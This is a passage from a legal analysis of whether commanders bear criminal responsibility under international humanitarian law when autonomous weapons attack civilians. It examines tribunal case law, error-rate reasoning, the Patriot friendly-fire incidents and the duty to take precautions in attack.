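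Buchan and Tsagourias add that the Rome Statute requires commanders to "repress" crimes, which the *Bemba* trial judges understood to include restraining and holding back. A commander can restrain a faulty weapon by having its software corrected or by taking it out of service. This is probably more reliable than trying to restrain mutinous troops. Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I also uses "prevent or repress", and Article 87 calls for disciplinary or criminal proceedings only "where appropriate".

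In the case of Jadranko Prlić, a Bosnian Croat leader, the tribunal's trial judges described control as the ability to prevent the crime or punish "the criminally responsible subordinate". The reference to punishment matters mainly because it implies that the subordinate can be criminally responsible, which a munition cannot be.

### Does the subordinate have to be guilty?

Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways round this difficulty. One is to attribute a guilty mind to the weapon itself. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge if he is aware of an existing circumstance, or aware that a consequence will follow in the normal run of things. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon is aware of a circumstance when it senses or recognises it, and of a consequence when its code has determined in advance what an attack will do.

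Even on this generous view of software, the argument fails in the bus case. The munition attacked the bus because it classified the bus as a match for its target profile, which described armoured vehicles. If it was aware of anything, it was aware of attacking an armoured vehicle. A soldier who honestly made the same mistake would not have the guilty mind, and the same should be true of a munition treated like a soldier.

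They prefer to drop the mental element, arguing that for command responsibility a "crime" need only be a prohibited act, such as an attack on a civilian network, whatever the attacker's state of mind. They cite weak authority for this definition, a passage in a trial judgment that refers to the prosecution's brief. They also argue that a commander must intervene before a crime is complete, when nobody can yet have established who is guilty, and that he need not know which of his subordinates is involved.

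A duty to intervene early does not make a commander liable when no crime follows. The judges in Prlić's case first required that a subordinate had committed a crime. Some crimes also have very little left without their mental element. The war crime most relevant to the bus is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Without the intention, only an attack that killed civilians remains, and a lawful attack can also kill civilians.

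The main authority on this point is the appeal of Naser Orić, the Bosnian commander at Srebrenica. In 2006 a trial chamber convicted him of failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb detainees in the winter of 1992–93. It did not find that any of those who beat and killed the prisoners was his subordinate. It connected him to the crimes through Atif Krdžić, who headed the military police holding the prisoners. Orić controlled Krdžić through two successive chiefs of staff. According to the news agency SENSE, the appeals judges found that the trial chamber had not clearly defined Krdžić's criminal responsibility, or decided whether Orić knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's conduct. They overturned the conviction, and neither side wanted a retrial.

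The ICTY (2008) held in that judgment that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the subordinate is criminally responsible, in addition to the usual three elements. The judges left open how precisely a court must identify the culpable subordinates, but insisted that "their existence as such must be established". Buchan and Tsagourias cite that paragraph of the judgment to show that a commander need not know who the perpetrators are. The passage may support that point, but it is hard to reconcile with their larger argument, because a machine is not a culpable subordinate.

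Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that the judges had only human subordinates in mind, and that command responsibility is about the commander's own neglect. Meloni (2007) describes it as an open question whether a superior is liable for the subordinate's crime or for a separate offence of failing in his duty. The subordinate's state of mind might seem less important if the offence is separate, but the Yugoslav tribunal developed the neglect theory that Buchan and Tsagourias favour and still required a guilty subordinate. In 2005, in the case of Sefer Halilović, a senior Bosnian officer, its trial judges described command responsibility as responsibility for an omission. The *Orić* ruling cites the appeal judgment in that case among its authorities. Coco thinks that a separate offence of neglect could one day cover AI systems, but that this could require significant legal development.

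### The excused soldier

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander who does nothing to stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians is liable even though the soldier is not. They therefore see no reason to require that a machine be guilty before its commander can be liable.

Many legal systems distinguish between justifications and excuses. A soldier who kills in self-defence has a justification, so the killing was lawful and his commander had no crime to prevent. With an excuse, such as mental illness, the killing is still unlawful, but the law does not blame the killer. In a later book that Spadaro discusses, Meloni argues that a commander can be liable for failing to prevent or report an excused subordinate's crime, but not for failing to punish him. Spadaro replies that excuses arise only in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind.

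That is true, but a more basic difference is that the soldier may have the mental element of the crime, while the machine has none. A soldier whose illness stops him from understanding that killing prisoners is wrong may still intend to kill them, and the law excuses him despite that intent. The machine's closest human equivalent is a soldier who fires at a bus because he sincerely believes it is a troop carrier. He needs no excuse, because he has not committed the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias blur this distinction by describing the impaired soldier as lacking the required mental element. If he did lack it, his case would be just as doubtful as the machine's and could not help to resolve it.

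Taken literally, the *Orić* formula would protect even the impaired soldier's commander, since a court could not find the soldier criminally responsible. But the appeals judges were not considering excuses and may not have meant to go that far. Even if Meloni is right about excused soldiers, that would make no difference for munitions.

Under current law, Spadaro has the stronger case. Accepting the weapon as a subordinate would also do less than its supporters might hope to hold a commander responsible for a strike that nobody could have predicted. A prosecutor would still have to prove control and some form of knowledge, and Buchan and Tsagourias concede that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to foresee everything a highly autonomous weapon might do. Their theory would matter most for commanders who had been careless about warnings. Coco imagines a general who knows that a weapon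 has mistaken civilians for combatants but deploys it in a city anyway, where it destroys a school. Coco finds it unclear whether command responsibility applies even to this general, because the weapon is not a legal person and has no criminal intent.

### When the operator is innocent

The commander's relationship with the operator is an ordinary one between two soldiers. Anyebe concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Command Responsibility Under International Humanitarian Law* that a commander is liable if he knows or ought to know that a human subordinate is deploying an autonomous weapon unlawfully. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that the subordinate has done something wrong.

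War crimes require different states of mind, but the operator in the bus case had no reason to expect the strike and so committed no crime. Spadaro concludes that the commander is not liable either, because the commander's liability derives from the operator's. A court would therefore not need to examine what the commander knew.

The requirement that a subordinate commit a crime can protect a commander who knew much more than the operator. Suppose the manufacturer had warned the commander the day before that the munitions sometimes mistook buses for troop carriers, and he ignored the warning. The operator, who never heard about it, is innocent, so there is no subordinate's crime. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander as a perpetrator. The Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one, but the prosecutor would have to prove the commander's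 own guilty mind.

The result changes if the operator knew about the defect. Suppose he has watched munitions from the same batch hit two buses that week, can see buses on the road, and launches another munition anyway. He may have committed a war crime, depending on how certain of the outcome the crime requires him to be. If he had told brigade headquarters that he intended to keep launching them, the commander had information about a subordinate's likely crime and a chance to stop it. Command responsibility would then work much as it does with an artillery crew.

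The content of the message to headquarters matters. At Orić's appeal, prosecutors argued that once he knew guards were mistreating prisoners, he must also have known that his subordinates in charge of the prisoners were criminally responsible. The judges answered that knowing a crime has happened is not the same, legally or factually, as knowing that a particular person has behaved criminally (*Knowledge of subordinates' conduct*, in the case-law database of IRMCT, the tribunals' successor). Similarly, a commander who receives a report that munitions have hit buses learns something about the weapon, but not necessarily that an operator knows about the problem and is launching them regardless.

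The commander may also become liable after the strike. If he learns a month later that the operator knew about the defect, and does nothing, he has failed in his duty to punish, even if he could not have prevented the attack. The tribunals treat the duties to prevent and to punish as separate. In a passage collected by the Case Matrix Network, judges held that a commander who could have prevented a crime cannot make up for failing to do so by punishing the culprits afterwards.

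The guilty subordinate does not have to be the operator. The ICTY held in *Orić* that a superior can exercise control through intermediaries, and that the subordinate can be guilty through any form of participation, including aiding and abetting. The subordinate could be a technician who found the fault and approved the munition anyway, or an intelligence officer who loaded a target profile that he knew would match buses. Spadaro extends this to the superiors of programmers and developers, provided that prosecutors can prove the programmer's or developer's own guilt, a causal link to the crime and a connection with the armed conflict.

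But at least one of these people must be guilty. Suppose the technician knew the sensor was faulty but thought the munition was going to a training range, while the operator knew the road was busy but not that the sensor was faulty. Possibly neither committed a crime, and the prosecutor cannot combine their knowledge to make one of them guilty.

Additional Protocol I is a little less strict here than the tribunals' statutes, because it refers to a subordinate's "breach" rather than a crime. An operator who could easily have checked the road for civilian traffic but did not bother may have breached the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Spadaro notes that failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. But Article 86(2) also covers disciplinary responsibility, so a commander who knew of such carelessness and tolerated it could be disciplined even if nobody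 had committed a war crime. An operator who made every check he could has not committed this kind of breach either.

Spadaro accepts that the malfunction involving the first bus may not be a war crime by the operator, but argues that it puts both him and his superior on notice about later launches. If the operator launches the same munitions along the same road the next morning, before engineers have examined them, he may have the guilty mind that he lacked the day before. The commander who let him do it could then be liable as his superior. To avoid liability, the commander might have to stop all use of the munitions until someone has reprogrammed them.

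## What must the commander have information about: the particular act or the risk?

Neither the brigade commander nor anyone else knew that a munition would hit the bus. If he were liable only when he had information about that particular strike, almost no commander who uses a weapon that picks its own targets could be liable. The international tribunals have held that sufficiently alarming information about the risk of a certain kind of crime is enough to put a superior on notice. Whether a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is on notice therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the risk.

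Suppose command responsibility does apply to the bus, either because the munition counts as a subordinate or because a member of the launch crew committed a breach.

### This bus, a civilian vehicle or some error

Any event is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted that the third munition would strike a bus beside a flooded quarry at twenty past two, but many people could have predicted that one of the munitions might attack a civilian vehicle, especially if they knew that civilians used the roads. An even broader description, that the software might make an error, would be foreseeable to anyone. A defence lawyer will therefore describe the event as narrowly as possible, while a prosecutor will describe it broadly.

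Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, describes the risk most broadly, writing that accidents with autonomous weapons are inevitable. She relies on "normal accident" theory, the theory that complex systems with closely linked parts will eventually fail, as the reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima did. But she does not think this puts commanders on notice. If a weapon's capacity for unexpected behaviour were enough, commanders of human soldiers would also be permanently on notice, since any soldier might commit a crime, and the knowledge requirement would be pointless. A commander who has read that image classifiers sometimes fail has learned little about his own munitions.

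The tribunals have also rejected the narrowest descriptions of what a commander must have information about. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a collection of appeal rulings, includes the case of Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the Rwandan radio station RTLM. He argued that he could be liable only if he had direct knowledge of what its journalists said on air. In 2007 the judges held that it was enough for him to have reason to know of a significant risk that they would incite serious crimes. It made no difference that nobody had denounced the broadcasts as criminal at the time. Similarly, a maintenance log could give a commander notice by recording that a munition locked on to a minibus during a trial, even if the entry doesn't mention the law of war and the technician filed it under sensor faults.

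### Beatings and torture at Foča

The most useful ruling on how closely a commander's information must match the crime is the trial judgment against Milorad Krnojelac, who ran the KP Dom prison at Foča in Bosnia for 15 months from April 1992. Guards there beat non-Serb detainees, tortured some of them and took part in killing others. The trial chamber held Krnojelac responsible as a superior for the beatings, which he knew about, but not for torture or murder. A beating becomes torture when the guard has a particular purpose, such as punishing the victim or extracting information. The chamber was not satisfied that Krnojelac had notice of any such purpose, except in one incident that was not charged.

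Prosecutors appealed, arguing that general information was enough under the Čelebići ruling. In September 2003 the ICTY's appeals chamber replied that Čelebići concerned how much detail a superior needs about a given offence, and did not allow a court to infer notice of one offence from notice of a lesser one. If torture consists of cruel treatment plus a further element, the superior must have information, "albeit general", about that element too, so having notice of beatings did not automatically mean having notice of torture.

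The judges found Krnojelac responsible for torture anyway, on the facts. On 8 July 1993 he had seen a guard beat a detainee, Ekrem Zeković, for trying to escape. The trial chamber had thought that this incident did not oblige him to find out whether guards were torturing others. The appeals chamber held that a single incident may be alarming enough to do so. It also considered that he knew guards often took detainees away for interrogation and some detainees had difficulty walking, and that he was at the prison almost every working day. The chamber also reversed his murder acquittals, because a detainee had told him that people were disappearing overnight and he was in a position to see bloodstains and bullet holes. His final sentence was 15 years, according to the ICTY's case summary.

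The element missing in this ruling was the purpose that legally distinguishes torture from other beatings, not a factual detail such as which detainee the guards would pick. The make of the bus and the exact software fault are also factual details, so requiring the brigade commander to have information about them would apply the ruling too strictly. He needed information about whatever made the attack unlawful. A report that the munitions sometimes select civilian vehicles would give him this, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on whether the target is civilian. A report that they sometimes miss and explode in fields would reveal a defect but little about the danger to civilians.

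The ruling makes prosecution harder when the crime has a demanding mental element. In 2014, in the case of Édouard Karemera and Matthieu Ngirumpatse, the Rwanda tribunal's appeals chamber confirmed that a superior must be aware of the subordinate's intent in crimes such as genocide, and cited *Krnojelac* as an example of the same approach. The war crime of intentionally attacking civilians also requires intent. Error reports are good evidence that civilians may die, but they do little to show that anyone will attack them intentionally. They would be more useful to a prosecutor if the alleged breach were a careless failure to take precautions, for which Additional Protocol I at least allows disciplinary action.

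### Five kinds of ignorance

The table applies the two tests to five different reasons a commander might not know what a weapon would do. It covers only the knowledge requirement, on the assumption that a subordinate committed a breach. The last column follows the *Bemba* pre-trial chamber, which read "should have known" as including a duty to seek information.

| Why the commander did not know | Does he meet the information test? | Does he meet the should-have-known test? |
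|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have known | No, because there was no information to have | No, because no inquiry would have uncovered the problem |
| The developer knew and did not say | No, unless a warning reached him or his staff | Yes, if a reasonable commander would have asked and received an answer; no, if the developer would have hidden the problem |
| He knew only an error rate | Possibly, if the rate and the local conditions together were alarming enough | Yes in the same cases, and possibly also if he never asked what the rate meant for his area |
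| The data reached him but were unreadable or too fast | Probably not for the strike in progress, but he may be on notice for later ones | Probably not for the strike in progress, unless he should have learned of the danger before launch |
| He avoided finding out | Yes, if he had the means and deliberately refrained; no, if he was merely careless | Yes in both cases, if an inquiry would have revealed the danger |

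Failures that nobody could have foreseen are rarer than they sound. An article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, mentions a fact about an area that soldiers knew well from earlier fighting but that nobody had programmed the weapon to consider. A developer might honestly call the resulting failure unforeseeable, although a platoon sergeant could have predicted it. Calling a failure unforeseeable is more plausible when the system keeps learning in the field. Another article for the Institute points out that even the most careful designers cannot control or predict what such a system will experience after it leaves them.

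Heller (2023), in *The Concept of 'The Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer had tested its object recognition and knew about the problem, but the officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime but could not convict the officer. It is unclear whose crime the programmer would have aided, since the officer committed none. The programmer's knowledge does not count as the commander's under either test. Under the should-have-known test, a court would also have to ask whether the commander should have requested the test results and whether the programmer would have provided them.

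Cases are harder when information arrives in a form that nobody can use. Buchan and Tsagourias consider a weapon that reports each target before attacking it. If a clear report shows that the weapon is about to attack a civilian target and the commander does nothing, they would infer that he knew. They would not infer this if the reports were incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage, and they doubt that a court could do so if the weapon attacked nanoseconds after reporting. A superior can be on notice of information he has not read, but nobody could have drawn a conclusion from data arriving at a thousand lines per second.

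This excuse applies only to what happened after launch. Heller observes that the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon make their decisions before the fighting starts, usually with more time and information than a soldier in combat has. A commander who had a week to read a trial report cannot excuse himself by saying he had too little time to read the data during the flight. If he knew before launch that he would be unable to follow the weapon's reports, he also knew that he could not rely on them for a timely warning.

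Buchan and Tsagourias write that commanders cannot escape the should-have-known test by pleading a lack of technical expertise. In their example, a commander fails to install an available upgrade that would help a weapon distinguish civilian from military targets. They argue that he should have known the old version was more likely to go wrong. Under the information test, that conclusion holds only if someone had told him about the upgrade or the information was otherwise available to him. They also accept that a commander who assessed the information reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion is not liable.

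The two tests differ most over commanders who fail to find out. Suppose the brigade commander tells his staff not to forward any trial reports because he does not want to know what is in them. He has the means to find out and deliberately does not use them, which the ICTY treated as equivalent to knowledge. If he had merely neglected to ask for the reports, he would probably fall outside Additional Protocol I, but an ICC prosecutor could argue that he should have known what was in them. The outcome might therefore depend on whether a court believes he avoided the reports deliberately.

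### What an error rate tells a commander

Now suppose the brigade commander had read a trial report with an error rate but no explanation of the errors. (All figures here are invented.) Let *p* be the chance that the munition misidentifies its target in any one engagement. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* engagements is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 40 engagements, this is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With a 5% error rate, it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and the commander should expect two misidentifications on average.

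An operator who launches one munition may see a 1% risk of error, while the commander who authorises all 40 engagements faces a one in three risk of at least one error. The same report can therefore alarm the commander more than the operator. The tribunals have never set a percentage, but in *Strugar* the appeals chamber rejected the requirement of a "substantial likelihood", so the commander could not defend himself just by showing that an error was less likely than not.

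The report may also state a different kind of error rate from the one the commander needs. The classifier in the earlier example labelled three in every hundred civilian lorries as armoured vehicles. The share of its targets that are genuine depends on the traffic, and need not be 97%. Suppose the search area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 300 civilian lorries. The classifier will mislabel about nine of the lorries, so even if it recognises every armoured vehicle, almost half of the 19 vehicles it identifies as targets will be civilian. To understand the danger, the commander needs to know both the error rate and how many civilians use the roads, but one officer on his staff may have the trial report while another has the traffic survey.

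The calculation for 40 engagements assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic for munitions that run the same software. Suppose a fault appears only in one kind of weather, which has a 1% chance of occurring on the day, and then affects all 40 engagements. The chance of at least one error is now 1% rather than 33%, but if there is one error there will be 40. The average number of errors is 0.4 in both cases. Most real weapons probably have some errors that affect a single engagement and others that affect every munition in the same conditions.

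Shared software also changes what a commander can learn from the first mistake. If errors are independent and he already knows the error rate, one mistake does not make the next engagement any riskier. But if errors have a common cause, the next engagement will probably go wrong too while the same conditions last, so a low error rate that may have been reassuring before the first launch no longer is.

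Even then, an error is not necessarily a breach. A munition that misidentifies a rocket launcher as a tank still hits a lawful target. Other errors kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime, because an honest mistake rules out the guilty mind. In Heller's view, this holds even if the mistake was grossly negligent. If the chance of a misidentification is 33%, the chance that one occurs and amounts to a breach is therefore lower, possibly much lower.

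Humans also misidentify targets. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan. If any known error rate were enough for notice, a commander of ordinary gunners would be on notice before every battle. But a munition's having a lower error rate than his gunners does not by itself mean he can ignore that rate. It still gives him information about the risk, and if the errors are concentrated on one type of civilian vehicle, he may be able to reduce that risk.

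The best-known reports of a military using AI with a known error rate concern Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. It is not an autonomous weapon, because humans decide whether to strike the people it marks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups. His sources said the army checked a sample of several hundred results, found about 90% of them accurate and approved the system for wide use. The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

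If Abraham's sources are right, the people who approved the system's use knew that about one in ten of its results was wrong. At that error rate, the chance of at least one error in 40 independent strikes is over 98%. This information also points more directly to a breach than a general report of sensor faults would, because the errors concern whether someone is a lawful target. But the relevant error rate is the one after humans have checked the results. Analysts may catch many of the errors if they carry out the independent examinations that the army describes, but they probably catch few if they spend about 20 seconds on each target, as the reports that Mako cites suggest.

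### After the first failure

Information about an earlier failure is usually more alarming than an error rate, but it is not always clear which weapons it concerns. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch (2015) asked whether unlawful acts by one robot would put a commander on notice only about that robot, or about every robot of the same make, model or programming. It also asked whether one type of unlawful act would give notice of other types.

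The ICTY held in 2008, in the case of the Bosnian officers Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura, that a superior's knowledge of past offences may put him on notice about the same group of subordinates, though not automatically. In a ruling on the Rwandan general Augustin Bizimungu, reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the test refers to the risk of "similar crimes". Soldiers in the same unit may have little in common except their training and their officers, whereas munitions of the same model may run identical software. The case for extending notice from one munition to the rest is therefore stronger, at least if they will operate in similar conditions. Extending notice to other types of unlawful act is harder after *Krnojelac*. If a munition has misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, its commander is not automatically on notice that it will attack soldiers who are trying to surrender.

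Heller argues that autonomous weapons have a "predictable unpredictability". He writes that an operator who kept using a weapon he knew had behaved unpredictably before could hardly plead ignorance, especially if the weapon had violated the law of war. Heller accepts that it may be impossible to prove a commander's knowledge the first time a subordinate commits a war crime involving such a weapon, but notes that the same is true of a soldier's first war crime.

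The US Army's Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how such information can accumulate. Patriot is an air-defence system whose radar and software classify approaching objects. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March local time, killing both airmen. The battery had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White, as The Register (2004) recounted. Fox News reported a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

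These shootdowns serve here only to illustrate notice, because they were accidents between allies, not violations of the rules that protect civilians, and Patriot crews were involved in the decisions to fire. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in "autonomous mode", but it still had a crew, whose operators FlightGlobal described as newly trained. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf.

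A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement and that no single cause was to blame, the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament. One factor was a failure in the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. FlightGlobal reported that Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training were also key factors. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

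Any Patriot commander who had heard about the Tornado's loss knew that the system might mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. He could not know why until the British and American findings came out in May 2004. The fault might have been in one aircraft's equipment or in criteria that every battery used. But a superior can be on notice without knowing the cause, and his uncertainty about it is a good reason to inquire. Before the findings came out, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, argued that Patriot crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if they could not tell missiles from aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

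Some people in the US military probably had a warning before the first shootdown. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force's finding that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and its puzzlement that nobody had produced a robust fix. But command responsibility depends on what an individual superior knew, not on what the army knew as an institution. A general who had seen earlier evidence of the problem could have been on notice before 22 March, while a lieutenant commanding one battery might have had no warning until he heard about the Tornado.

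### Trusting the machine

According to SpaceNews, the task force also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Giving operators a greater part helps only if they are willing to disagree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even against evidence. A passage about the Tornado, quoted in The Register, described inexperienced troops who were "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". Coyle thought there was plenty of evidence against the system's output. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British.

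Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the should-have-known test guards against automation bias, because commanders must scrutinise what a weapon reports rather than assume it is reliable. The information test covers some of the same cases. If a staff officer tells the commander there are buses on the road while the screen shows a troop carrier, the commander has conflicting information. A court would ask what he should have concluded from all of it in the time he had, and trusting the screen would not in itself excuse him.

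A commander may also have information about the bias itself. He might know that his operators approve every target the software suggests, including errors that instructors plant during exercises, just as he might hear that his soldiers have been drinking. Because this information concerns his human subordinates, it could give him notice of their future breaches even if he knows nothing about how the software works.

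### Should he have used the weapon at all?

None of this applies to a commander who had no warning. Buchan and Tsagourias do not expect a commander to foresee everything, but they argue that a reasonable one would not deploy a weapon that he cannot control, cannot reliably predict or has not tested. If they are right, he was at fault when he authorised the launch, and his inability to predict the result counts against him.

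This argument does not fit Additional Protocol I well, because a commander who has no idea what a weapon will do does not necessarily have information that someone is going to commit a breach. It fits the Rome Statute better, but the test there is still whether he should have known of a crime, not whether he should have used a different weapon. The argument also depends on what it means to predict how a weapon will act. If the commander had to predict each target, he could never use a naval mine, but if he only had to predict roughly how often the weapon would attack civilian vehicles in the conditions he expected, a well-tested munition might be predictable enough.

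Crootof objects that it would be "morally unjust" to hold anyone criminally liable for a weapon's independent and unpredictable actions when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that proposals to extend command responsibility to such cases in effect create a crime of negligence. She draws on the legal scholar John Coffee to distinguish tort law, which puts a price on harmful conduct, from criminal law, which prohibits it. Because fatal accidents are common in war, she fears that a negligence standard would turn every commander into a war criminal. She also doubts that courts could confine the standard to autonomous weapons, since careless use of other weapons can be just as deadly.

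Her prediction about every commander seems exaggerated, because a prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander had been careless. She herself notes that many states already criminalise some negligent conduct that harms people, and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. Her moral objection is stronger, but it does not apply to everyone who failed to predict a particular strike.

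Suppose one commander uses munitions that engineers have tested in rain, dust and heavy traffic, and one hits a bus because of a fault nobody had imagined. Another commander knows that nobody has tested the munitions in rain, but sends them out in a downpour over a road he knows civilians are using. Neither could have predicted which vehicle a munition would hit. Crootof's objection applies to the first commander, whose conviction would be hard to justify. The second had information about a specific gap in the testing and about the people it put at risk. Crootof might not object to prosecuting him if his conduct was reckless, since she accepts that someone who recklessly deploys an indiscriminate autonomous weapon in a city could be guilty of a war crime.

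It is less certain that the second commander meets the information test, because he knew about a gap in testing but not that the weapon fails in rain. But the tribunals have required only information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and knowing that an untested weapon is operating over a busy road is arguably alarming enough. If a court disagreed, his superiors could still discipline him. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Crootof quotes, treats a failure to seek precise information as culpable negligence, "punishable at least by disciplinary sanctions".

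## Which measures are feasible when the behaviour cannot be predicted?

A commander who has a warning becomes liable only if he then does too little. The last clause of Article 86(2) requires superiors to take "all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress the breach" (ICRC text). Many precautions work even when nobody can predict how a weapon will fail. If the brigade commander keeps the munitions away from roads that civilians use, he protects buses from every software fault, including those nobody has thought of.

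### Feasible, or necessary and reasonable

The words "within their power" limit the duty to what a particular superior could do. A brigade commander can redraw a search area in ten minutes but cannot retrain a classifier. A defence ministry official may be able to order the retraining but not to decide where the munitions are sent.

The Rome Statute instead requires "all necessary and reasonable measures" within the commander's power. Buchan and Tsagourias, following the *Bemba* trial judges, explain that a measure is necessary if it is appropriate for preventing or repressing the crime, and reasonable if it falls within the commander's effective control. The Statute separately lists a duty to submit the matter to the competent authorities, which Additional Protocol I covers in Article 87. The difference in wording probably matters little in practice, because it is hard to imagine a court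 convicting anyone for omitting a measure that was feasible but useless, such as sending a recall signal to a munition with no receiver.

The most important ruling on how much a commander must do is the ICC's appeal judgment in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. He spent most of the campaign in Congo while his militia fought across the border in the Central African Republic. He had set up inquiries and put a few soldiers on trial, but the trial judges thought these measures far too limited. On 8 June 2018 the appeals chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. The two dissenters, Judges Monageng and Hofmański, would have upheld the conviction.

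As Buchan and Tsagourias read the appeal judgment, a flawed measure counts against a commander only if the flaws were serious, he knew about them, and he had the authority and practical means to correct them. The majority also warned against hindsight. A court must identify a specific measure that was open to the commander and that a diligent commander would have taken; it cannot simply compare the crimes with a list of things he might have done. A commander may consider how a measure would affect his operations, and choose the least disruptive one he can reasonably expect to work.

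This would help the brigade commander. In hindsight, investigators could easily list measures that would have saved the passengers, such as excluding one road junction from the search area. But they would also have to show why a diligent commander would have excluded that junction, given what the brigade commander knew before the launch. His lawyers could add that a munition out of radio contact is as remote as a subordinate can be. That argument is good for the two hours of flight but weaker for the decision to launch, which he made at his own headquarters with his staff present.

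### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to the commander's own decisions. It sets out the precautions an attacker must take, even if no one has received a warning and no subordinate has done anything wrong. A speaker at a roundtable of the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) counted seven components in the article.

The first is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) points out that this duty covers all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting, whereas most of the treaty article covers only attacks. The duty is an obligation of conduct, so an army can fulfil it and still harm civilians. The care required generally increases with the risk to civilians, according to *Principle of precautions* by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber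 defence centre in Tallinn.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Quéguiner explains that they need not own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but they must use the most effective means reasonably available and get more information if they are in doubt. He criticises American strikes in Iraq in 2003 on buildings where the attackers believed, but did not firmly know, that an enemy leader was present. He also cites the view that an attacker must update his information if time passes between planning and attack. That is hard to do with a munition that searches for two hours. When the brigade commander authorises the launch, he can verify that the target profile describes armoured vehicles and that enemy armour is in the area, but not a vehicle that the munition has yet to find.

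Planners must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack that they should expect to cause excessive harm. If it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. The remaining duties are to give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit, and to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage.

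States outside the treaty have the core duties too. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out customary Rule 15, which requires both constant care and all feasible precautions.

A commander does not incur command responsibility just by breaching Article 57. Spadaro explains that the article is a rule about how to attack, and breaching it can make the state responsible, whereas command responsibility arises from someone else's crime. Suppose the commander approves the launch without looking at a traffic survey on his desk, and the operator, who has never seen the survey, follows his orders correctly. The commander may have breached Article 57, but no subordinate has committed a breach that he failed to prevent. If the commander instead forbids flights over the main road during the school run, and does nothing when he knows the operator keeps ignoring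 the order, Article 86(2) may apply. Giving and enforcing such an order would help him comply with both articles.

### What "feasible" means

Neither Article 57 nor Article 86 of Additional Protocol I defines "feasible", but the word has an accepted definition. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines "feasible precautions" in almost the same words. The British declaration covers the word wherever it appears in Additional Protocol I, so it applies to both articles.

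Feasibility depends on both military and humanitarian considerations. A commander does not have to send a scout team through a minefield to look at each vehicle, but inconvenience alone does not make a precaution unfeasible. Delaying a launch for 20 minutes while a drone checks the road may be feasible on a quiet afternoon but unfeasible when enemy tanks are about to overrun a bridge.

The United Kingdom also declared that commanders must reach decisions on their assessment of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". The principle is older than the treaty. In the Hostages case, the American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on the charge of devastating northern Norway in 1944. He had ordered the devastation because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, but the judges assessed his decision on the situation as it had honestly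 appeared to him.

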